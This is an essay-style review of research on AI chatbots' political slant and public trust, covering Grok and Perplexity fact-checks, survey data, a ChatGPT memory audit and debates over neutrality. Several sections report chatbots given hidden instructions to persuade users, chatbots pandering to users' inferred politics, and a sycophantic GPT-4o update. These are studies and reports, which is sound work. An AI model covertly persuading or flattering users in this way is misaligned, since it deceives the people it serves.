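Still, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for one side as persuasively as it could, so people had good reason to be wary of it, though not the reason given in the warning. Some of the misconceptions are also less clearly mistaken than others. Whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a question of fact, but whether a government in difficulty should cut its spending depends partly on priorities.

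### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

Users of X can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of the roughly 22 million interactions with the two accounts. According to Indicator, an online publication, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message that Grok received in its first six months on X, though some people ask it as a joke.

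People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. The political make-up of X can't explain both patterns, because both chatbots' accounts are on X. Users seem to choose a fact-checker partly by its brand, although some Democrats may ask Perplexity because they already use it for web searches.

Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters were in earlier research. So despite its brand, Grok was evidently not just telling its mostly Republican users that their side was right. The result doesn't establish how accurate each party's posts are in general, because users chose which posts to question, and members of both parties were more likely to question Republicans' posts.

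Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both checked. On 13.6%, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%).

Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. xAI's instructions to the public account may be part of the reason. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the company had pushed the public Grok to the right, while a business version without those instructions gave more neutral answers. The versions may differ in other ways too,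 and a chatbot that replies in public within a minute may have less time to search.

*Fact-check?* (2026) compared Grok's replies to queries about 29,294 posts with Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write on X. Contributors had written no note for 84.4% of the posts. X displayed a note on 968 posts, and only 55 of those notes appeared before someone asked Grok. The median displayed note came 7.3 hours after the first query, whereas Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X never displays such notes. Someone who rejects Grok's answer because of who owns Grok will therefore often find no other verdict attached to the post.

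### What happens when people learn the name

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Republicans were presumably more willing to accept what Grok wrote.

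A chatbot's name is a much subtler cue than a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased and explained why, but a label that identifies Grok doesn't mention bias, so participants must have made the associations themselves. The obvious association is with Musk, who is among the best-known figures in American politics, while few people could probably name Perplexity's chief executive. Grok's own record could also matter, including the antisemitic posts of July 2025, and the experiment can't separate the effect of Musk's reputation from that of Grok's.

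An average across both parties would hide this kind of effect. Suppose an anonymous fact-check improves the accuracy of both parties' beliefs by 10 points, and adding Grok's name changes this to 13 points for Republicans and 7 for Democrats. If the groups are the same size, the average is still 10 points, so the name would appear to make no difference.

The fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Every citation in it carried a blue or red badge showing whether the source leaned left or right, yet the chatbot's lean made little difference to whether people accepted its verdicts.

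These results may differ because political cues matter most when people are defending their own beliefs, as they were in the ChatGPT experiment. People in the experiment by He and colleagues were judging headlines that somebody else had written. This doesn't explain the reaction to Grok, since those participants were also reading fact-checks. A famous owner may be a stronger cue than a list of news outlets, or the chance to question the chatbot and see its sources may have outweighed the cue. Nobody has compared these explanations directly.

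Labelling a fact-check as AI may make it more effective with some audiences. In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed of true and false political posts, and randomised the posts' features to isolate the effect of each kind of fact-check (LSE USAPP blog, 2025). Checks attributed to AI or to Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks attributed to independent fact-checkers did. In an earlier experiment cited by He and colleagues, people with little trust in news organisations responded more to warning labels from an AI than to labels from other sources. Republicans may therefore suspect AI of a left-wing bias and still prefer it to human fact-checkers. However, these findings concern what people do with posts, and someone can decide not to share a post without changing their mind about it.

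### The QuitGPT campaign

Personal donations by a developer's executives can also give its chatbot a political reputation. In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* points out that the gifts were personal and that OpenAI itself has not donated to super PACs.

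After public records revealed the donations, activists started QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Organisers interviewed for *Raving Against the Machine* also said the donation prompted the campaign. Futurism reports that the campaign also objects to the use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and accuses ChatGPT of harming users' mental health through sycophancy.

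None of these complaints is about ChatGPT giving right-wing answers. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer saw the strongest left-wing slant in OpenAI's models and later, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*, in Grok. Someone who guessed either chatbot's slant from its company's politics would probably have got the direction wrong.

The boycott also shows that people can stop using a chatbot without losing epistemic trust in it. Futurism describes Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer who cancelled his $20-a-month subscription because of Brockman's donation. He may still have believed what ChatGPT told him about programming, or even about politics. If researchers used cancellations to measure distrust, they would count people who object to the company but not to the chatbot's answers.

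The campaign's size is hard to establish. TechRadar reported thousands of pledges early in 2026, and by November the organisers claimed 700,000, according to Everything PR News. Pledging is free, and some people who pledged may never have paid for ChatGPT or may have kept using it.

Market figures don't settle the question either. fnnews (2026), a South Korean news site, reported in February that a post about the campaign had drawn more than 40 million views. It also cited an estimate by the research company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Most or all of that fall came before the campaign attracted wide attention, so other causes, such as competition, are more likely. QuitGPT cited the shrinking share, and a claim that ChatGPT's users "skew young and progressive", as reasons to think a boycott could work.

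There is better evidence that public criticism affected Brockman. The QuitGPT campaign was still active in June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026). The Brockmans had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation, and had given it $25 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that, after an intense backlash, Brockman would not fulfil the promise. QuitGPT was probably only part of that backlash, because the super PAC was itself controversial.

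The campaign resembles a mass version of the strong warning that Democrats read in the ChatGPT experiment. Both mention Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. But the researchers finished collecting their data in early January, before the campaign became widely known. If they repeated the experiment now, more of the Democrats in the group that read no message might already associate ChatGPT with Trump because of the news, so the warning could appear to have a smaller effect.

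### What one-off American experiments leave unknown

In the ChatGPT experiment, people read a warning, talked to the chatbot and reported their views in one sitting. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive, but this effect might not last. If people remembered ChatGPT's arguments but forgot the warning, the warned group might slowly end up as persuaded as the unwarned group. If they forgot the arguments too, both groups might gradually return to their original beliefs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most of the effects of chatbots that defied partisan expectations had disappeared after four weeks.

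It is also unclear how much a warning affects people who already know a chatbot well. Someone who has used ChatGPT at work every day for two years has a lot of evidence about it, so a paragraph about its training data may have little effect. Repeated accusations from politicians they trust could have more. DiGiuseppe and Robison call for research on repeated use in real settings, as well as on other models and topics.

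Each participant in the experiment also received only one cue. Outside the laboratory, the same person may hear from Trump that AI is "woke" and from QuitGPT that OpenAI's president funds Trump. These cues might cancel out, or people might remember only the one that makes the chatbot seem like an opponent. OpenAI can also respond to criticism, but participants saw no such response.

In these experiments, the researchers chose what people used or read. Users of X choose between Grok and Perplexity themselves, and a political cue may have its largest effect on that choice. If most people who distrust Musk never ask Grok anything, we can learn little about its actual users from the responses of people assigned to read its fact-checks.

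Results could differ considerably in other countries. "Biased against your party" is a simple message where nearly everyone leans toward one of two parties. Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so a warning there would have to specify which of them the chatbot favours, and people might care more that an American or Chinese company had made it. The subject could also matter. Both experiments dealt mainly with claims that experts can assess, so they provide little guidance on how a warning would affect a conversation about a moral question, such as whether murderers deserve to die.

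The largest gap is that neither experiment varied both the chatbot's slant and what people were told about it. Researchers could randomly assign people to a balanced or a slanted chatbot, and separately to a warning about bias or no warning. If the warning reduced trust in the slanted chatbot much more than in the balanced one, it would be helping people decide which chatbot to trust. If it reduced trust in both equally, a false warning would lower trust as much as a true one.

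## Surveys and records of real use

In most of the experiments, researchers decided who talked to a chatbot and which topics they discussed. Surveys can show how many people choose to ask chatbots about politics and whether they expect fair answers. Records from real accounts can show what answers people get. All the surveys discussed here are American, and most date from the months before the November 2026 midterm elections.

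### How many people use chatbots for politics

Far more people use chatbots than use them for politics. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24%, Grok at 8% and Claude at 6%.

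Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information range from 8% to 40%, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University. The group attributes the lower figure to Pew's February survey and the higher one to the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic non-profit, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections. The 8% is hard to check because none of the questions Pew has published from that survey are about elections, though it has held some questions back.

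Other polls show a similar spread. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44% do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a Change Research poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Schaul cites a March survey by the Polarization Research Lab that found few Americans use AI to understand politics directly, but nearly half occasionally use it for news.

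| Pollster | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, February | Using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Polarization Research Lab | Americans, March | Using AI for news at least occasionally | Nearly half |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, April | Ever using chatbots to learn about politics | Up to 44% |
| Change Research | 1,892 registered voters, May | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
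| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |

Wording probably explains much of the spread. Pew and the Polarization Research Lab asked about news only a month apart and got very different figures. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", while the lab's figure is for AI in general. Someone who reads the AI summary above Google's search results might say no to Pew's question and yes to the lab's, and 60% of adults told Pew that they read such summaries. The subject of the question matters too. A person who asks ChatGPT how the Senate works is learning about politics, but may have no plans to ask about a candidate.

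The same behaviour can produce a percentage twice as high when it is calculated from a different population. Pew's 13% of all adults and 27% of chatbot users are the same people. Change Research surveyed only registered voters, whom it recruited through online advertisements and text messages.

The period a survey covers also affects its results. Pew interviewed people more than eight months before the election, when many had no reason to look up a candidate. Someone who tried AI once for an election years ago would count as a user if asked whether they had ever done so, but may not if asked about current habits or plans.

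The estimates of 8% and 40% could therefore both be right. The figures of 13% and 15% seem the best guide to how many Americans deliberately go to a chatbot for news or for information about candidates. A much larger group reads AI-written text about politics in search results, often without asking for it.

Records of prompts don't rely on people to remember their habits accurately. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on more than 150 million real conversations. In August 2026, about 650,000 prompts a week were about Republicans or Democrats and about 40,000 were about the midterms. Between 70% and 85% of the people who asked about these subjects used ChatGPT.

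Evertune is a marketing company, and its totals are hard to interpret without knowing how well its collection of prompts represents chatbot users. Their ratio is more useful. People wrote roughly 16 prompts about the parties for each one about the midterms, so a test of voting advice covers only a small part of political use. Even the larger total may leave out questions about abortion or the death penalty that mention neither party. The figures may also miss requests on X, where people ask Grok and Perplexity to check posts.

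### Distrust over politics and distrust over accuracy

Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab, told Schaul that Democrats and Republicans alike "don't trust AI to be neutral" and aren't using it to decide how to vote. In Verasight's April survey, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, including 38% who were completely uncomfortable. This discomfort doesn't necessarily mean that they think chatbots are slanted, since someone could consider ChatGPT fair and still think that voters should make up their own minds.

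Pollsters have asked more often about accuracy than about political bias. In a 2024 poll by AP-NORC (a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC) and USAFacts, 64% of Americans were not confident that election information from chatbots was reliably factual (Nerozzi, 2024, *Majority of Americans don't trust AI-generated election information, poll finds*). Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Distrust of the information's accuracy was a major reason for 45%, behind lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%). Pew didn't offer political bias as an option, so someone who avoids ChatGPT because they think it is "woke" may have chosen accuracy as the closest answer.

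None of these surveys reports separate figures for distrust over politics and distrust over accuracy. The difference matters to developers because each kind of distrust needs a different fix. More balanced answers on abortion, for example, won't help if users think a chatbot gets polling dates wrong. A pollster could ask the same people whether a named chatbot would get the facts right and whether it would represent their side fairly. The answers might still overlap, because people tend to form one overall impression of a source.

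Pew's party breakdown covers confidence in companies rather than in chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024 the parties barely differed. The share of all adults with little or no confidence was 59% in both years, so Republicans probably became more confident and Democrats less so.

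Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, so one would expect the opposite if perceived slant were the main influence on confidence. Other influences seem to be stronger. Views of government may be one, because confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also moved along party lines. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans who lacked that confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. As with the QuitGPT boycott, people may object to a company and still believe its chatbot, so the Pew figures are only indirect evidence about epistemic trust.

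The trend in use is clearer than the trend in trust. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but the question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The old wording counted people who had tried one and stopped, so use may have grown by more than 16 percentage points.

Attitudes to AI in elections are hard to track over time because pollsters ask different questions. Before the 2024 election, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* reported that only 8% of adults thought it would be a good thing for voters to use chatbots to decide how to vote. Verasight instead asked people about their own comfort with this. Both results indicate reluctance, but comparing them can't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

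Low trust in chatbots should also be compared with trust in other sources. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Nick Hagar of Northwestern University reported that all 20 people interviewed for his research preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. Twenty interviews can't show how common that view is, but they suggest that a person might say in one survey that AI isn't neutral and in another that it is more neutral than the news.

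These results may not apply in other countries. Americans have formed their opinions of chatbots during a partisan dispute over "woke AI", and voters elsewhere may care more about whether a foreign company's chatbot gets the basics of their politics right.

### Princeton's audit of ChatGPT accounts

Surveys don't record the answers people received from chatbots, and most tests of answers use the developer interface, without a user's history. The Algorithms+Elections Project tried to fill this gap with a field audit of ChatGPT's memory in people's own accounts. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms.

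Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. The questions, which political scientists had chosen, were of four kinds:

- candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption
- the current administration, such as how tariffs had affected the country
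- voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most
- local election news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron

The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order and were not told which had used memory.

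To separate the effect of memory from random variation, the researchers subtracted the average gap between answers under the same setting from the average gap between answers under different settings. In an invented example, one person's answers score −1 and −0.5 with memory on, and 0 and 0.5 with it off. The four possible pairings of a memory-on answer with a memory-off answer have gaps of 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 1 point. Two answers under the same setting differ by 0.5 points, so the effect of memory is the remaining 0.5.

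In the real data, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points, with the largest effect on questions about news. The Algorithms+Elections Project summarises this as personalised answers containing more partisan slant, but the measure shows only that memory changed the slant, because it counts a change toward zero the same as a change away from it.

On a second measure, which accounts for direction, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own side when memory was on. That is about 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3, if 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points. The average would be the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest didn't move. If both parties' answers shifted equally, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers only about 0.16 points further apart than with memory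 off.

Individual answers sometimes moved much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. Both answers moved toward the user's side, but by the graders' scores, this made the Michigan answer more slanted and the Ohio answer more balanced. This pattern could be common if ChatGPT's usual answers lean slightly left.

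Two of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. Two cases are too few to show that memory makes recommendations more likely. Even if memory had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both came from the half of the answers given with memory on.

Answers with memory on were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage of the Algorithms+Elections Project's post that the journalism site Nieman Lab quotes. Sources and tone barely changed overall, so the slant seems to come from emphasis, which a user would struggle to notice without seeing the other version.

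The design provides strong evidence that memory caused the shift, because the same person asked the same question with only the setting changed. It may still understate the overall effect of personalisation. Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's full name and general location, so those answers may be personalised too. The researchers also supplied the questions. A user who has argued with ChatGPT about immigration for a month, and then asks a follow-up question in that conversation, might get a more tailored answer.

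*AI Pandering* (2026) suggests as much. In that study, language models played users with various political personas who never stated their ideology. These simulated users held longer conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and both chatbots adjusted to the ideology they could infer. A simulated partisan probably reveals more about its politics in a few messages than most real users do in months of asking about recipes and spreadsheets, which may be why the shift in the Princeton audit was so small. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also used personas instead of real accounts, to examine how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions affect its answers.

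The Princeton figures are preliminary. The researchers plan further experiments and warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data. The Algorithms+Elections Project gave the same headline figures when it republished the post on 18 November. The sample is small, and people who let researchers send questions through their ChatGPT accounts may differ from those who wouldn't.

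### When a model has to choose a candidate

Recommendations were rare in real accounts, but one test required them. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on work by Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor. Convovo used the developer interface to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%.

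The local electorate had only a limited effect on which candidate the models chose. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Princeton audit supports this objection. Few users will see a preference that appears only when someone forbids hedging. But the forced choices still matter, because a model with such a strong preference might also express it through emphasis, where users are less likely to notice it. Neither study tested whether a model's forced choices are connected to what it emphasizes.

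### Partisan sites among the sources

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up slant from the pages it finds. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. It published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site and only one identified a cited site as partisan.

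| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Judging by the percentages, each chatbot gave 24 answers, so small differences mean little. ChatGPT's lead over Copilot is four answers. The overall rate also doesn't apply to ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites.

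In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Readers could see the site's name but not who was behind it. For example, two of the sites covering Alaska's Senate race were The Alaska Independent, from American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, from the Republican-aligned group One Nation. Neither name reveals the site's politics. Even an Alaskan could confuse The Alaska Independent with the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local news outlet that reported on both sites.

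Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. The imbalance therefore doesn't prove that the chatbots favoured left-leaning sources, because a search system that treated every site alike would also cite the side that published more. Telling readers who owns a site would help without requiring developers to equalise the citations.

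NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR found a similar problem the following month. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which NPR asked ChatGPT questions that a voter might ask. One question was which House candidates in a Michigan district care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site presents itself as a source of local reporting, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It was one of ten sites that each promoted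 one Democrat in a competitive race. ChatGPT cited at least one article from this network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

A count of citations doesn't measure the slant of an answer, since ChatGPT could cite the Beacon for McCann's plan and still describe his opponent's plan equally well. But in the Michigan example, the source seems to have affected the ranking. A candidate whose supporters publish 16 articles about him will appear to have more detailed policies than one whose supporters publish none. OpenAI couldn't have found this with its 2025 bias test, because the test left out answers that use web search.

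The developer still has some control over which sources reach the user. Google's products avoided the sites that ChatGPT cited, but the two companies' systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why.

### From answers to trust in ordinary use

The audits mainly provide evidence of how design choices affect chatbots' answers. The Princeton researchers changed only the memory setting, so they can attribute the shift in answers to memory. But none of the audits measured whether users found an answer slanted or trusted it less. Participants in the Princeton study already read every answer before sharing it, so the researchers could help fill this gap by also asking them which side each answer favours and whether they believe it.

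Surveys provide evidence about people's trust in chatbots and use of them, but pollsters don't know which chatbot answers their respondents have read. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so their opinions of chatbots' politics must come largely from reputation or from AI text they see elsewhere. If a survey found that people who call AI biased use it less, the perceived bias might have discouraged them, or they might call it biased because they have never tried it.

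Surveying only current users can also hide the effect of perceived slant on trust. Suppose 100 people think ChatGPT is slanted, and 60 of them stop using it for that reason. The other 40 stay because the slant doesn't bother them. A pollster who surveyed only current users would find that people who see a slant trust ChatGPT about as much as everyone else, and might conclude that slant doesn't affect trust, having missed the 60 who left. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

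## Arguments over whether developers should aim to be seen as neutral

Nobody has yet shown how much perceived slant reduces trust in ordinary use, but developers have to decide now whether to train their chatbots to seem neutral. Andrew Hall thinks they should, at least on questions that depend on values, though he raises several of the serious objections himself.

### The case for training on users' perceptions

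Hall proposes that a company regularly survey small groups of users, train an AI model to predict their judgements of slant, and use that model to test and adjust the chatbot. The model would be essential because training the chatbot needs far more ratings than a company could afford to collect from people. According to Harrison, Hall hopes companies would keep adjusting their chatbots as political norms change.

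Hall's main argument is about legitimacy. No fact settles whether to abolish the death penalty, so someone has to choose the standard for a fair answer, and he would rather the public chose it than executives or officials. In *AI’s Political Architecture* he adds that a company's own model is poorly suited to grading answers, because it may miss a slant it picked up in training.

Stray and colleagues argue from mediation, where neutrality matters because it keeps both sides' trust. They think one AI source that everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by only one group, and that such a source could correct errors on all sides. The experiment that warned people about ChatGPT's politics gives this some support, since people held on to more of their misconceptions after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

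However, trust doesn't help to correct people's errors if a developer wins it by having the chatbot avoid every fact they don't want to hear. Neutrality also may not be the only route to broad trust. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to one side of a conflict sometimes succeed, and suggest that researchers explore whether an openly partisan AI could too.

### Disputed facts and false balance

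If one party rejects a well-established fact, training a chatbot on people's perceptions of slant could teach it to avoid that fact. Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant". He would use people's ratings for contested values, and separately test whether the model is accurate and whether it can tell the two kinds of question apart. This is probably the best reply, but someone still has to decide which questions belong to which kind. Hall calls deciding when evidence is settled "enormously difficult", and asks companies to start by being open about how they do it.

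A chatbot can also state a fact and then undermine it with false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of bias in news writing, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It cites research suggesting that journalists who want to prove their neutrality may add the other side's talking points even when these have no factual basis, and evidence that false claims can sway an audience even when accompanied by a fact-check. A developer that trained a chatbot to seem neutral would have the same incentive as those journalists.

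Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that excluding its supporters may turn them against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence. They suggest choosing which positions to include in an answer by how many people hold each one. If an answer has room for four positions, any sufficiently like-minded quarter of the population is entitled to representation. This rule seems reasonable for views about how to punish murderers, but it is a bad rule for reporting the murder rate, because the number of people who believe a figure doesn't affect its accuracy.

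False balance isn't inevitable, though. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral responded to users who were sceptical about science, and none moved toward false balance. Llama's use of language asserting a scientific consensus roughly tripled. But the sceptics might have seen that language as further evidence of bias, in which case training on their ratings would discourage it.

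### Whether neutrality protects the status quo

Hall concedes that neutral answers could reinforce existing arrangements, and says "There's no clean solution to this". A developer that feared looking biased might also make its chatbot avoid controversial issues. American broadcasters faced a similar criticism under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required licensed stations to cover such issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that networks avoided them so they wouldn't have to give airtime to everyone.

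Stray and colleagues address a stronger version of the objection, taken from critics of formal equality, that treating two sides equally preserves any inequality between them. They reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which often helps the less powerful. They also argue that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker.

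The strength of the first reply depends on the issue. If 80% of people want higher taxes on the very rich and the rest are opposed, giving the two sides equal weight makes each opponent count four times as much as each supporter, and the opponents may include some of the most powerful people in the country. The second reply is stronger, but it gives a reason to want a shared source of information without showing that the source treats the weaker side fairly.

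### Flattery that passes for fairness

People often call a chatbot unbiased when it agrees with them, so a company that asked users to rate their own conversations could end up rewarding flattery. OpenAI has already had trouble with user feedback. Hall recounts in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

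The best reply is to have people of all parties rate the same answers, as Hall's studies do. An answer that flatters a conservative would then also have to satisfy liberals. Suppose a chatbot flatters users on both sides, and 80% of people on each side call the answers they received fair, but only 30% call the other side's answers fair. The chatbot scores 80% if users rate only their own answers, but 55% if both sides rate every answer. A balanced chatbot that 70% of each side calls fair would then score higher.

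This is harder when the flattery depends on a chatbot's memory. The company would need to show strangers answers from real accounts, which may contain private details, or rely on volunteers and invented users.

### Neutrality as one value among several

Even a perfect measure of perceived neutrality would leave out other things people want from a chatbot. Schaul quotes Ceren Budak as saying, "Neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about". She is more concerned that answers could harm people, especially those who are already vulnerable. Ratings by party can miss such harm. If most Democrats and Republicans approved of an answer that demeaned a small religious group, the group's objections would barely affect either average.

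Hall advises companies to decide which values are non-negotiable and be neutral about the rest. Ceron and colleagues make a similar point about training data, warning that giving every opinion an equal chance to flourish could even violate constitutions or human rights.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) argues that AI should be accurate about facts and avoid taking sides between lawful views on partisan questions of value. This rule is clearer than a list of a company's values, but it requires neutrality even toward cruel views if they are lawful, and countries differ in what they allow people to advocate. Any such limit is a political choice, but a company that publishes its exceptions at least lets users see that choice.

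### The influence that comes with seeming neutral

A reputation for neutrality is also a source of power. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that this reputation matters for malicious campaigns as well as for fact-checking. A company could earn trust through years of fair answers and then start to favour a candidate. Users who had stopped checking its answers might be slow to notice, so a hidden slant could do more harm than an open one.

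Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot with a hidden slant can change users' views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

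| Effect | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in how biased the chatbot seemed, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The open conversation made the chatbot seem far more biased, yet it changed attitudes about ten times as much, so a company doesn't need to seem neutral to persuade. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeming neutral, because the open conversation contained much more argument. The hidden chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject. When the subject did come up, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

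People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more in response to the hidden persuasion than people who hadn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The warning experiment is still better evidence that seeming neutral makes a chatbot more persuasive.

The hidden persuasion made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. It didn't detectably reduce their trust in the chatbot or the number of messages they sent during the eight weeks, so a company that watched only trust and current use might have missed the problem.

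These results make hidden slant less alarming when a chatbot has to introduce the subject itself. They are weaker evidence about users who ask about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A slanted chatbot would not need to introduce the subject in those conversations. The experiment also covered a single issue and used only a restrained system prompt. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, but think that training a model to persuade could produce larger ones.

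### Managing trust and deserving it

Developers can influence users' trust by changing the impression a chatbot makes, but to deserve that trust they have to improve how it treats people and evidence, whether or not users notice.

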